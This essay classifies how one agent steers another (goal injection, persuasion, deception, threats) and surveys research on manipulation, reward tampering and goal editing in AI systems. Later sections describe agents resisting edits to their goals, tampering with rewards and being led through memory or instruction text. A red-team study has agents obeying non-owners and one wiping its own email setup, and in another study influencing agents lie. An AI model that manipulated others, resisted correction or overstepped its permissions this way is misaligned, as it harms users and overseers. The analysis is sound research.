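# How one agent can steer another: goal injection, persuasion, deception and threats

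## Four ways to change what another agent does

An agent is anything that chooses among options based on what it wants and believes. People are agents, and so, for many purposes, are companies, animals, and computer programs that plan or negotiate. Agents spend much of their effort trying to influence one another, as a lawyer does with a judge, a robber with a cashier, or an advertiser with a shopper. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied how one agent steers another, largely in separate literatures, and they divide the subject differently.

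One agent (the influencer) can try to steer another (the target) in four ways. Goal injection changes the target's goal by writing to whatever stores or encodes it, without giving the target a reason. Persuasion changes the target's beliefs or plans with evidence or arguments that the target weighs for itself. Deception intentionally steers the target through a false belief that the influencer does not share. A threat is a conditional plan to make the target worse off than a stated baseline unless it complies, and coercion is getting the target to act by threatening it.

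### A model of the target

Decision theory's standard picture of an agent has four parts. The agent has goals, which a utility function represents: a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. It has beliefs, in the form of probabilities. It has inputs, meaning whatever reaches it from outside, such as measurements, documents and messages. And it has options. For each option the agent takes every outcome that might follow, multiplies how much it wants that outcome by how probable it thinks the outcome is, and adds up the results. The sum is the option's expected utility, and the agent picks the option with the highest one. In symbols:

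EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a, e) × U(o)

Here a is an option, o an outcome, e the agent's inputs, P its probabilities and U its utility function. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019), a review of economic work on persuasion, uses essentially this rule for the person being persuaded. She first revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the probability formula for updating on evidence, and then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

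Few real agents calculate like this, but the formula is still useful because each symbol stands for something an influencer could try to change.

### Borrowing a machine

Suppose that B owns a machine and A asks to borrow it. If the machine comes back, B ends up better off by 8, counting whatever A gives in exchange. If it doesn't, B ends up worse off by 12. Refusing is worth 0. Writing p for the chance that B gives to the machine's return, lending is worth

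8p − 12(1 − p) = 20p − 12

At p = 50% that comes to −2, so B refuses. Lending is better for B than refusing only when p is above 60%. A can try four things.

A can persuade B by showing it a genuine record of A's past loans. If A returns four out of five machines and B didn't know this, the record raises p to 80%. Lending is then worth +4, so B lends. B still wants what it wanted before, and its belief is now more accurate.

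Now suppose A returns only half of what it borrows and forges the record. If B can't spot the forgery, p again goes to 80%, and B reasons exactly as it did in the honest case. B still expects +4, but on average it gets −2.

A can also leave p unchanged and threaten B with a penalty of 5 for refusing. Let q be the threat's credibility, the probability B assigns to A carrying it out if B refuses. Refusing is then worth −5q to B and lending is worth −2, so B lends if q is above 40%. B still considers the loan a bad bet, but lends because A has made refusing worse.

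Finally, if A can edit B's stored values, it can change the value B assigns to a lost machine from −12 to 0. Lending is then worth 8p to B, or +4 at a 50% chance of return, even though A has given B no evidence and changed none of its beliefs.

| Route | What changes in B's calculation | Lending, as B now reckons it | Refusing, as B now reckons it | Lending, by B's original values and the real odds |
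|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Persuasion | Chance of return rises to 80%, correctly | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Deception | Chance of return rises to 80%, wrongly | +4 | 0 | −2 |
| Threat | Refusing now risks a cost of 5 | −2 | Below −2, if q is above 40% | −2 |
| Goal injection | A lost machine counts as 0 | +4 | 0 | +4 by the new values, −2 by the old |

The last column is not a general rule about which routes hurt the target. A reliable borrower that has lost its papers might forge a record that happens to be accurate, and B would benefit from the lie. Honest evidence can also lead a target to a terrible outcome, as an example below shows.

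The example does provide a test for sorting cases. The first step is to identify which term changed: the values, the probabilities, or what the influencer has attached to an option. If a probability changed, the next step is to check whether the target's new belief is true and, if it is false, whether the influencer shares it. If A misremembers its own record and passes the error on to B, A has misinformed B without deceiving it. The check has to cover every belief that led to the choice. With the accurate forgery, B estimates the odds correctly but wrongly believes the document is genuine, and A used that false belief to influence B.

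A threat also influences B through a belief, namely that A will impose the penalty. A warning can work the same way. If A points out that an idle machine will probably rust, at a cost of 5, the arithmetic is the same as before, and B again lends when it thinks the damage is more than 40% likely. But the rust does not depend on A, whereas a threat creates the cost in order to change B's choice. Telling a threat from a warning therefore requires knowing where the cost came from, which the formula doesn't show.

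The routes also differ in what would undo the change. A persuaded B goes back to refusing if new evidence pushes p below 60%. A deceived B goes back when it discovers the forgery. A threatened B goes back when the threat loses its credibility or A loses the means to carry it out. Nothing the edited B could learn about A would restore the −12. It now lends at any chance of return above zero, so it would lend the machine even to a borrower it knew would almost certainly steal it. All four versions of B lend the machine to A, so telling them apart takes further questions or evidence.

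### What economists and computer scientists distinguish

Kamenica starts from the premise that preferences, technology and information drive behaviour, which gives three ways to influence it. Incentives, such as payments or the threat of violence, change people's preferences over actions. Technology makes an outcome easier for the decision maker to achieve. Persuasion supplies information.

Technology is on the economists' list but is not one of the four routes. If A fits the machine with a tracking device that raises the chance of return to 80%, B will lend, and A has changed the chance itself rather than just telling B about it. The economists' list omits goal injection. When Kamenica writes of changing preferences by incentives, he means "induced" preferences, such as B's ranking of lending against refusing, which changes because the consequences change. What B ultimately wants stays fixed.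 Deception is also missing, at least from the models under review, because the receiver in them knows how the sender's information comes about and draws the right conclusions from it.

The four routes also leave out payments. Offering B 3 for lending the machine would change its decision just as a threat can, and whether something counts as a threat or an offer depends on the baseline. *Paying and Persuading* (2025) models how payment and information work together when a sender privately observes a changing situation and wants a receiver to act. The sender can change the receiver's payoffs by paying it, or change its beliefs about those payoffs by revealing information. The sender can always do best with a contract that uses payment as a last resort, only after the sender has committed to revealing the situation from then on. In one example, which resembles a loyalty scheme, the sender reveals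 information selectively until a random promotion date, then reveals everything and pays.

Computer scientists who build negotiating programs have needed more detailed lists. In *Reaching agreements through argumentation*, Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik (1998) gave their software agents six kinds of argument taken from studies of human bargaining: threats, promises of future reward, appeals to a past promise or reward, appeals to precedent (which point out a conflict between the listener's words and its past actions), appeals to prevailing practice, and appeals to self-interest. In their running example, a robot prospecting on Mars needs another robot's camera to search a dim area. When the owner refuses, the first robot either threatens to smash the camera's lens or offers to sort the owner's mineral samples. Kraus and colleagues did not consider the six exhaustive and doubted that anyone could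 draw up an authoritative list, because the force of an argument depends on its context.

In terms of the formula, the threat and the promise attach consequences to options, while most of the appeals work on beliefs. An appeal to self-interest points out that an action serves a goal the listener already has. It may contain no new information, and it works only because real agents have limited time and powers of inference. A perfect reasoner would already have noticed the connection. The arguments in this system serve to add or remove an intention or to change a preference, but only indirectly. Kraus and colleagues assumed that agents may be untruthful, so they stipulated that a message can change the receiver's mind only through the receiver's own evaluation of it. That stipulation rules out goal injection, but whether a given agent is this well defended is an open question in each case.

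Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, had proposed something similar, a "double filter" against influence, with one filter for beliefs and one for goals. An agent accepts a new belief only if it seems relevant and credible, and adopts a new goal only if it sees that doing so serves goals it already has. Castelfranchi also noted that promises and threats cannot change what someone believes, which he called Pascal's law. In the machine example, a penalty of 5 can make B lend, but neither that nor a penalty of 500 can make B believe the machine will come back. This gives one fairly firm boundary between the routes, since threats change the target's choices but not its beliefs about anything except the threat.

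We can also classify steering by its effect on the target. *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus* (De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2020) borrows a model from family therapy in which one party has a set of desires and the other makes a set of proposals. Every possible activity falls into one of four regions: both desired and proposed, only desired, only proposed, or neither. The first party may keep or drop each region after the exchange, which makes sixteen "relational styles". For example, someone who wanted cards or a film, and hears a proposal of a film or tea, may stick to cards or a film, switch to a film or tea, settle on the film, or decide to go out instead. These styles describe where the target ends up but don't show how it got there, since the switch to a film or tea could follow a good argument, a threat or an edit.

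The most recent scheme comes closest to the four routes. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), Smith, Guo and colleagues study programs built on language models, and separate persuasion, deception and coercion by how each shapes the target's decision. Persuasion supplies information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its reasoning, deception introduces false premises, and coercion changes the incentives attached to the target's options by threatening and imposing penalties. They add that the three often combine in practice, as when an agent making a threat lies about there being no way out. A bluff is a simple case, because if A doesn't intend to impose its penalty, it relies on both a false belief and a threatened penalty. Their scheme leaves out goal injection because they follow psychologists in treating influence as working through the target's reasoning.

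### Is manipulation a fifth route?

Philosophers have mostly discussed this subject under the name "manipulation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) opens with the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to do X when she plans to do Y. He has run out of reasons to give her and is unwilling to use force. He could charm her, exaggerate the merits of X, make her feel guilty, nag, lead her to doubt her own judgment, or let her know that he will sulk. People would ordinarily call any of these manipulation. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion, but they disagree about what the tactics have in common.

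One family of theories holds that manipulation bypasses reason. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defends a version in which the influence is hidden, so the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. This fits subliminal messages and misdirection, but it fits nagging badly because people notice when they are nagged. A second family treats manipulation as trickery, which leads the target into a false belief, misplaced attention or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. Nagging and peer pressure are hard to explain this way because they need not trick anyone. A third family treats manipulation as pressure, meaning penalties for non-compliance that fall short of coercion. This covers nagging but not trickery. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as trickery or pressure. Others, including Felicia Ackerman and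 Shlomo Cohen, think that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will ever capture it.

The search may have been so hard because Irving's tactics change different terms in the expected-utility model. Exaggeration falsely raises a probability, so it is deception. Sulking makes an option worse for the target, so it is a mild threat. If B already put the chance of return at 58%, lending would be worth −0.4, and a sulk that lowered B's utility by 1 would be enough to make B lend. Theorists of pressure want a line between this and coercion, and one proposal defines coercion as incentives so strong that no one could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. The formula has no such line, only a point where the choice changes. When the target is nearly indifferent, a mild penalty can reach that point as surely as a severe one.

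On this reading, "manipulation" is a word for objectionable uses of the other four routes rather than a fifth route. The person using the word has a further complaint, such as concealment, exploitation of a weakness or disregard for the target's good. Anne Barnhill makes a related point about applied ethics. She thinks agreeing on a definition matters less there than identifying which feature of an influence leads people to call it manipulative and asking whether that feature is objectionable. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King held much earlier that some manipulation controls its target as fully as coercion does, and some no more than persuasion does.

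An example from Joel Rudinow shows why it helps to ask which term changed. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer believes him and brings him in. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules require her to admit anyone the police report as suicidal. The man changed the officer's beliefs but changed only the psychiatrist's situation, though most people would say he manipulated both. Claudia Mills distinguishes more generally between altering the external features of someone's choice and altering internal ones, and prefers to reserve the word "manipulation" for some cases of the second kind. Joseph Raz similarly wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals".

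Raz's phrase about perverting how someone reaches a decision could mean feeding them falsehoods or rewriting what they want, which the four routes treat separately. Philosophers of free will use "manipulation" in the second sense, for the radical reprogramming of all or most of an agent's mental states by neurosurgery, indoctrination or supernatural means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "global" manipulation and notes that few people have explored how it relates to the everyday kind. Goal injection is a narrower version, which may change only one goal.

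Another example suggests that honest argument can be manipulative. Moti Gorin, whose reasoning appears in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, imagines James, who will inherit a fortune when Jacques dies. James knows that Jacques believes in God and thinks life without God would be meaningless. He gives Jacques arguments against God's existence that look sound and that he himself accepts. The arguments convince Jacques, who loses his faith and takes his own life, as James had hoped. By the test above this is persuasion, because James changed Jacques's belief by argument and shares the new belief. Many readers will still feel that James manipulated Jacques. Both descriptions can be right, because the test covers only the mechanism, while the charge of manipulation concerns James's purpose. The case shows that a target can be harmed even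 if it hears only reasons the speaker accepts.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tries to break manipulation into measurable parts and proposes four axes.

- **Incentive:** whether changing a person's behaviour, beliefs or preferences would raise the reward that the system receives in training. A service that earns more from predictable users has an incentive to make its users predictable.
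- **Intent:** whether the system behaves as if it reasons or plans about how the influence serves an objective, as opposed to influencing people by accident.
- **Covertness:** how far the person is unaware of the way the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** on one definition they discuss, whether the person would have been better off on balance without the action.

Each is hard to define or measure. An incentive to manipulate is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, because a randomly configured system could in principle manipulate by luck, and a system with an incentive may fail to act on it. Establishing intent usually requires access to the system's model of the world, which is seldom available in readable form. Asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes. Measuring harm requires comparing the person with how they would otherwise have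 turned out, which is difficult because people also change for ordinary reasons.

These axes describe the influencer and the results, whereas the four routes describe what happened inside the target. In the machine example, A has an incentive and an intent in every case. The forged record is covert and harms B, the threat harms B but is entirely open, and the genuine record is neither covert nor harmful. Goal injection could be open or covert, since B might watch the edit take place and be unable to stop it. The two schemes overlap because deception and threats are defined partly by intent, although one can often see which term changed without knowing anything about the influencer's mind. If a program tries thousands of messages and keeps the ones that work, and those happen to mislead, the target has a false belief that perhaps no one intended.

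### Cases that strain the division

True statements can mislead. Suppose A has borrowed ten machines and returned five, and gives B five genuine receipts, four for returns and one for a loss. If B takes these for a fair sample, B is misled about how A chose them, and p goes to 80%. A knows the sample is skewed, so this is deception, even though every statement is true.

The verdict changes if B knows that A picks the evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion*, by Kamenica and Gentzkow, shows that a prosecutor who chooses what evidence to gather and present can raise the conviction rate, even before a rational judge who understands what the prosecutor is doing. Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's beliefs average out to where they started, so the prosecutor can choose how they spread around that average. A can do the same with B. Suppose the 50% reflects two equally likely types of borrower, one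 that would return the machine and one that would not, and A itself does not know which it is. A proposes a test that every returner passes and that two-thirds of non-returners also pass. A pass raises p to 60%, just enough to make B willing to lend. Five borrowers in six pass, so B goes from never lending to lending five times in six, with an expected gain of zero. B knows all this and holds no false belief at any stage. This is persuasion by the definition, even though A has arranged to get all the benefit.

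Emotional appeals are hard to classify because a single speech can work in several of these ways. If A describes how badly it needs the machine, B may learn something, and if B cares about A's welfare, it can take this into account like other evidence. If A makes B dread the guilt that would follow a refusal, the guilt is a penalty attached to refusing. If the appeal leaves B caring less about its machine for the next ten minutes, it resembles a brief edit to B's values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that philosophers who tried to count every non-rational influence as manipulation ran into the same difficulty. Graphic pictures of the effects of smoking may add no information, and an appeal to the Golden Rule works by having people imagine how something would feel, yet neither seems manipulative as such.

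Framing fits the model less well. Some evidence suggests that patients accept an operation more readily when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% fatality rate. The two figures are equivalent, so no probability should change, and neither the values nor the penalties attached to each choice have changed. An agent that followed the formula would choose identically both times. Someone who uses framing exploits the target's departure from the formula, and the four-way division has no natural place for that. Smith and colleagues classify framing as persuasion, which is a reasonable convention, but the word "weighs" then adds very little to the definition of persuasion.

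Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, gives the hardest case for the boundary between persuasion and goal injection. Almost everyone thinks a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone they disagree with is fine, and most people think it is wrong to brainwash others into willing obedience. Armstrong asks what follows if the conversation is also brainwashing. He wrote that no human could overwhelm most other people in ten minutes of talk and rewrite their goals into anything else, but that an AI might be able to. He concluded that people's stated preferences and their choices both suggest that ten-minute conversations are fine, but that people approve of them partly because of what they assume a conversation can do. It is hard to say how much of that approval would survive if the assumption no longer held.

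The case is hard to classify because A used talk, as in persuasion, but changed B's values, as in injection. One way to classify it is by whether the content of the talk mattered. If A could have installed the opposite goal just as easily with another ten minutes of equally pleasant talk, then the quality of A's reasons doesn't explain where B ended up, and the conversation was a means of writing a goal into B. If the talk would have failed had the reasons been bad, it was persuasion, however quick. Gorin has suggested a similar criterion for manipulation, as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. How closely influence tracks reasons is a matter of degree, though. A skilled debater can win an audience for either side of many questions, and nobody would call that goal injection.

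How sharp the division is therefore depends on how the target is built. If B stores its values and its probabilities separately, and revises the probabilities only on evidence, there is a fact about which of them A changed. Goal injection changes the values, while persuasion, deception and threats leave them as they were. The line between persuasion and deception is then as clear as the facts about what is true and what A believes. But a mind may store what it wants and what it expects in the same connections, and take in arguments through the same channel by which it acquires habits and tastes. Ten minutes of conversation may change both together. One can still ask what evidence would reverse the change, and whether worse reasons would have produced it just as well. When the answers are mixed, whether to call the episode persuasion or injection depends on which answers one chooses to count.

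## Writing a goal into a mind that can be read and edited

Goal injection requires no evidence or penalty, but A needs access to whatever encodes B's goals. A can send B a loan record or a threat from anywhere. But to change the −12 that B assigns to a lost machine to 0, A has to find what encodes that number and edit it, and the edit has to survive whatever B does next.

Finding a goal is harder than finding something that affects behaviour. Suppose A alters something in B and B starts to lend. A may have changed what B wants, or may only have given B a habit of saying yes. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes how animal researchers tell the two apart. They give a rat a little training in finding water in a maze, then move the water. If the rat stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence that it had a goal and combined it with what it now knew, whereas a rat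 that keeps going there was acting from habit. The difference matters to A because a habit works only while requests look familiar, but a B that counted a lost machine as 0 would also lend in situations A had not foreseen.

A also has to make the change in B's final goal, meaning what B wants for its own sake, or in something that B never recalculates. If A writes "lend the machine to A" into B's current plans, B will recalculate, get −2 and drop the plan. Lending is an instrumental goal, which B holds only as long as it believes that lending serves something else.

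Even then the edit may not last. B may restore its values from a backup, or later learning may gradually undo the change. B may also hold the same value in more than one place. Herd, Read and colleagues, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, discuss a Christian who loses his faith but still thinks that helping the poor is worthwhile. He first valued it as a way of serving God, then came to value it for its own sake. Deleting only the religious goal from his mind would therefore have left the charitable one in place.

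Herd and colleagues also describe how the concepts that define a goal can change while the goal itself stays the same. For example, someone might decide that cows are pets too and deserve the same protection. They mean ordinary learning, but an influencer could do this on purpose. A could leave the −12 where it is and edit B's concept of loss, so that B never counts a machine in A's shed as lost. If B then checked its values against a backup, it would find no difference, because the −12 would be unchanged.

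### Reading and writing

Read access lets an outsider inspect a mind, and write access lets the outsider change it. An outsider can have either one without the other. For example, anyone can read a company's published charter, but only its members can amend it, and a thief can wipe an encrypted disk without being able to read it.

Read access alone makes persuasion, deception and threats easier. If A can see B's numbers, it knows that B lends above 60% and can design a test that brings a passing borrower to exactly that threshold. It also knows that B currently rates lending 2 below refusing, so threatening a penalty of 20 would work if B thought the threat more than 10% likely to be carried out. If A can also see which documents B checks and which it takes on trust, it knows what to forge. With complete read access, A could copy B and try messages on the copy until one worked. None of this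 changes B's −12. A can edit the copy, but the copy doesn't own the machine, and replacing B with it would require write access.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much reading a network can help someone who controls only its inputs. The study used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model, which is a network trained to predict text. AI research agents wrote plain-language descriptions of what makes individual neurons, small units that each output one number, fire. Using only a description, another model could distinguish passages that would fire the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone who can read the network this way has considerable influence over what happens inside it, but making a neuron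 fire is far from giving the network a new goal, and the effect may end when the text is removed.

Developers can also write a goal into an AI system while reading very little of its internals, and this is how they usually change one. They fine-tune a finished model by training it further on chosen examples. For each weight, or adjustable number in the network, the training procedure calculates and applies a small change that would bring the output closer to the examples. Developers therefore don't need to know where a goal is stored, but they also don't know what else the training has changed.

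### Is there a slot to write to?

Some systems do have a separate place for the goal. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) concerns agents that follow a rule of the form

π(a | s, φ(g))

Here π gives the probability of taking action a in situation s, g is the situation that the agent should bring about, and φ(g) is an encoding of g. A good encoding keeps everything the agent needs to choose the best actions and drops whatever is irrelevant to reaching the goal. Because g is a separate input, anyone who can replace it can redirect everything the agent has learned toward a different goal. Finding the goal in these agents is trivial, so injecting a new one requires only access to that input.

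A capable mind may not have a single slot that holds its objective, because training rewards behaviour and many internal arrangements produce the same behaviour. The first advanced artificial minds may have many partly conflicting drives and rules of thumb, and the goals they end up with may depend on how they resolve those conflicts when they reflect on them. If so, building a mind with anything like a stable goal slot is a difficult problem in itself, and training a system until it cares somewhat about diamonds in some situations does not solve it. A much more capable system might eventually resolve its conflicts and pursue a single objective. It would then have something like a goal slot, and good reason to prevent anyone else from accessing it.

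It is uncertain how a tangle of drives would settle. A system whose drives mostly favour diamonds might or might not end up maximising diamonds. Besides its final goals, a system with many parts probably needs somewhere to hold its current subgoal so that the parts work together, much as a walker's legs have to be coordinated on which foot moves next. An outsider could overwrite that subgoal, but the system updates it constantly, so the change would last only until the next update.

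*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) tests whether a goal is visible in a network's weights. The researchers trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks that every network could master. They then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. Once the sample was large enough to judge, the classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because so many different weights can implement the same goal that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. The result is a good reason not to expect to read a goal directly from the weights, but it is weaker evidence that outsiders can't find the goal at all. Someone who has one of these networks can also run it on a few points from each task, which would soon show which one it had learned.

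Spreading a goal across many concepts offers some protection against editing. Herd and colleagues discuss a proposal by Richard Loosemore in which very many concepts carry motivational value, so that a shift in any one of them barely changes the whole. Loosemore was worried about accidental drift, but the same design would also weaken a targeted edit, because an influencer would have to change many values together. At the other extreme, an agent might have one rigid definition of whom to obey. Herd and colleagues expect that people would try to hack such a definition, because whoever succeeded would control the agent.

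### Why a target protects its goals

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses agents that act to maximise a numerical reward. A reward function, usually a computer program, calculates this reward from information about the world. An agent can tamper with either the reward function itself or the information the function receives. For example, a self-driving car might find a GPS fault that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. Tampering with the function corresponds to goal injection, and tampering with its information corresponds to deception.

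The running example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function starts out rewarding rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the error. Two other squares let the agent flip the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1.

The diagram of this problem shows a series of moments, each with a state of the world, a reward function and the resulting reward. One path of arrows runs from the agent's action to the next state, and from that state to its reward. The designers intended the agent to earn reward this way, by moving diamonds. But a second path runs from the action to the next reward function, and from there to the reward, so the agent can also earn more without doing anything the user wants. An agent that maximises whatever reward it receives will set the values of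 rocks and diamonds to +1 and then collect both.

Everitt and colleagues study an agent that tampers with its own reward. Applying their analysis to an outsider means adding a second actor whose actions can also change the reward function. Their account of how the target regards such a change should still apply, because it depends on the consequences of the change and not on who makes it. Their safeguards do not carry over in the same way, because they remove the agent's own motive for tampering but not the outsider's.

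Suppose B discovers that A is about to change the −12 to 0. B can allow this or prevent it without losing anything, and the chance of getting the machine back is still 50%. B's choice depends on how it values its future.

| How B values its future | What B expects to do after the edit | Allowing the edit | Preventing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By whatever values it will have at the time | Lend | +4 | 0 | B welcomes the edit |
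| By its present values | Lend | −2 | 0 | B prevents the edit |
| By its present values, as if they would go on guiding its choices | Refuse | 0 | 0 | B doesn't care |

The first row is the standard reward maximiser. It adds up R(Sₜ; Θₜ), the reward for state Sₜ under the reward function Θₜ at time t, over all future times t. The other two rows replace Θₜ with Θₖ, the reward function at the moment of decision. Everitt and colleagues trace this change to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code.

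The second row shows why an agent with a fixed final goal resists having it edited. Even without any special attachment to the goal, the agent foresees that a later self with other values will make choices that look bad by its present values. On the grid, this agent avoids the user's square and gathers rocks, so it protects the designers' mistaken goal as carefully as it would have protected the right one. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would generally want to preserve their goals.

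The agent in the third row plans as though it would always act on its present values. It sees no gain or loss in a change of goal, so it neither avoids the user nor touches the two reward squares. It passes the user, gets corrected and gathers diamonds. But it has no more reason to stop a stranger from changing its reward function than to stop the user. A design that leaves an agent open to correction therefore also allows goal injection, unless something else checks who is writing.

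Herd and colleagues give a more familiar version of the first two rows, in which a device would keep someone in permanent ecstasy, switching off just long enough for them to look after their physical needs. A person who judged the offer by present goals would refuse, because those goals would stop mattering to them and go unfulfilled, while someone who added up future reward would accept. Herd and colleagues doubt that real minds keep the two methods apart. People attach value to ideas as abstract as "a new source of pleasure", so the device may look attractive even by their present values. Forecasting the state of the world before every choice also takes a lot of computation, so Herd and colleagues suggest that an agent might do this for its actions and steer its own thoughts with a method that needs less computation.

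The simplest kind of reinforcement learner just repeats whatever was followed by reward. It does not predict the effects of its actions, so it would not seek out an edit unless it had already experienced that edit by chance.

### When a fixed goal does not lead to resistance

An agent that judges everything by its present values will still sometimes allow an edit. If the chance of return were 80%, B would lend with or without the edit, so it would have nothing to protect on this loan. If the edit would make B lose 2 by its old values, B would still come out ahead by 1 if A paid it 3 to accept. But B also has to consider later loans. The edited B would lend even to borrowers who were certain to steal, losing 12 each time by the old values, so the more such borrowers B expected, the more it would charge to accept the edit. B would also give in if it would lose more by preventing the edit than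 by accepting it.

Everitt and colleagues identify three assumptions behind their result that such an agent will only ever want to preserve its reward function, and each points to an exception. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions, which is false when others can read the function. If C deals only with agents that value keeping promises, and can check whether they do, B might gain by giving itself that value. An outsider that can't edit a target's goal could therefore still cause the target to change it, by reading the goal and being known to act on what it reads.

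The next assumption is that the reward function carries no information about what will happen in the world. If the user's reaction to a change would reveal something useful, the agent may make the change to see the reaction. The last assumption is that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on which reward function the agent has. An agent that wants to be content with little violates this assumption, because its goal is partly about which goals it has.

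An agent that is uncertain about its goal and is trying to learn what its user wants can treat a trustworthy correction as information rather than interference.

### Points of entry in present AI systems

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, uses tools and exchanges messages. There are four places where an outsider could try to change its goals.

| Point of entry | What the influencer changes | How long the change lasts | What access it takes |
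|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training has set | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | The ability to train the model |
| Activations | The numbers that the network computes as it runs | While the intervention continues | Control of the running computation |
| Stored memory | Notes that the agent saves and reloads | Until someone corrects the notes | The ability to write notes, or to get the agent to write them |
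| Instruction text | What the model takes as a request | While the text remains in view | The ability to put text in front of the model |

Changes to a model's weights last the longest, but it is hard to control what fine-tuning changes. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) fine-tuned models with hidden objectives to admit factual errors, then checked whether they would also reveal the objectives. One experiment varied only the standing instruction that accompanied the training examples. With an instruction to admit factual errors, the fine-tuning drew out 0% of the details of the hidden objective in two of four tasks, and in three of the four when the task included a decoy. With an instruction describing an uncompromisingly honest character, it drew out more details than before in two of the four. An instruction to be dishonest helped in one. A hypothesis from earlier work, that training changes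 the model itself less when the instruction already produces the behaviour, might explain the zeros. Whether training models to confess produced a general change or a narrow one depended on a sentence or two of context.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's character by accident. *Objective Matters* (2026) compares fine-tuning objectives, the formulas that score a model during training, using the same harmless data and holding subject area, architecture and optimisation fixed. After training on only 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, the models were about equally vulnerable to attack. With more training tokens, the choice of objective became a main influence on how well they resisted attack and how far their persona drifted. A persona is not quite a goal, but these results suggest that fine-tuning a model for an innocent purpose may also change how it behaves outside that purpose.

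Changes to activations are quicker and easier to undo. A researcher looks for a pattern of activity associated with some concept, expresses it as a list of numbers called a steering vector, and adds it to the network's activations while the model runs. Only some readable patterns change the model's behaviour when amplified. In a preliminary result in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner found that a pattern's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will do so.

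When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most activations make little difference at any given moment, and an influencer would have to find the few that do. The team also replaced individual neurons with values simulated from the plain-language descriptions. In the range where a neuron fires strongly, these values recovered 73% of the damage that the researchers judged recoverable. Both are precise interventions on computation, but unlike the rat experiment, they don't test whether the subject pursues a new aim when circumstances change.

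A model might notice such an intervention. Work from October 2025, listed in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, found evidence of language models introspecting on their internal states, so a model could conceivably check itself for tampering. However, a check that works only occasionally would not stop an influencer who keeps trying.

Stored memory and instruction text are easier to reach, and in some agents saved text can become part of the instructions. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes six agents with email, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent's persona, operating instructions and user profile were stored in text files that the software gave the model on every turn. The agent could edit all of these files and also save long-term memories. An outsider with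 no access to the files could therefore change them by persuading the agent to write something down, and the model would then receive that text as part of its own instructions.

Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break the agents and found at least ten significant security breaches. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases, including agents that obeyed people other than their owners and unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another. In the first case, a non-owner asked an agent to keep a secret, then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so after asking the non-owner to confirm, it reset its email setup and lost access to its mail.

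The researchers showed that these vulnerabilities exist in a working system, but they were looking for counterexamples and did not estimate how often such attempts succeed. They had also gone against the software's security advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent directly.

Whether the email case counts as goal injection is debatable. The agent took on a task from a non-owner, who had no authority over it. But if its underlying aim was to help whoever was writing, that aim never changed, and the non-owner only gave it an immediate goal that served that aim. The case looks more like injection if the agent had a settled aim of serving its owner and the messages displaced that aim, though its outward behaviour would be the same.

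Text is an imprecise way to set a goal, even for people who are entitled to set it. When Shapira and colleagues told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it answered the same messages repeatedly, and they needed several days of revisions to get the behaviour they wanted. *Inter-Agent Influence* also used written instructions to give one agent the goal of influencing another. The influencing agent sometimes changed the request it was supposed to get approved, made false claims when told only to persuade, or refused to influence the other agent at all. The researchers had to use other language models to detect these runs.

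### How readable current networks are

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break language models down into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work that can help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such translations, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar turn away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

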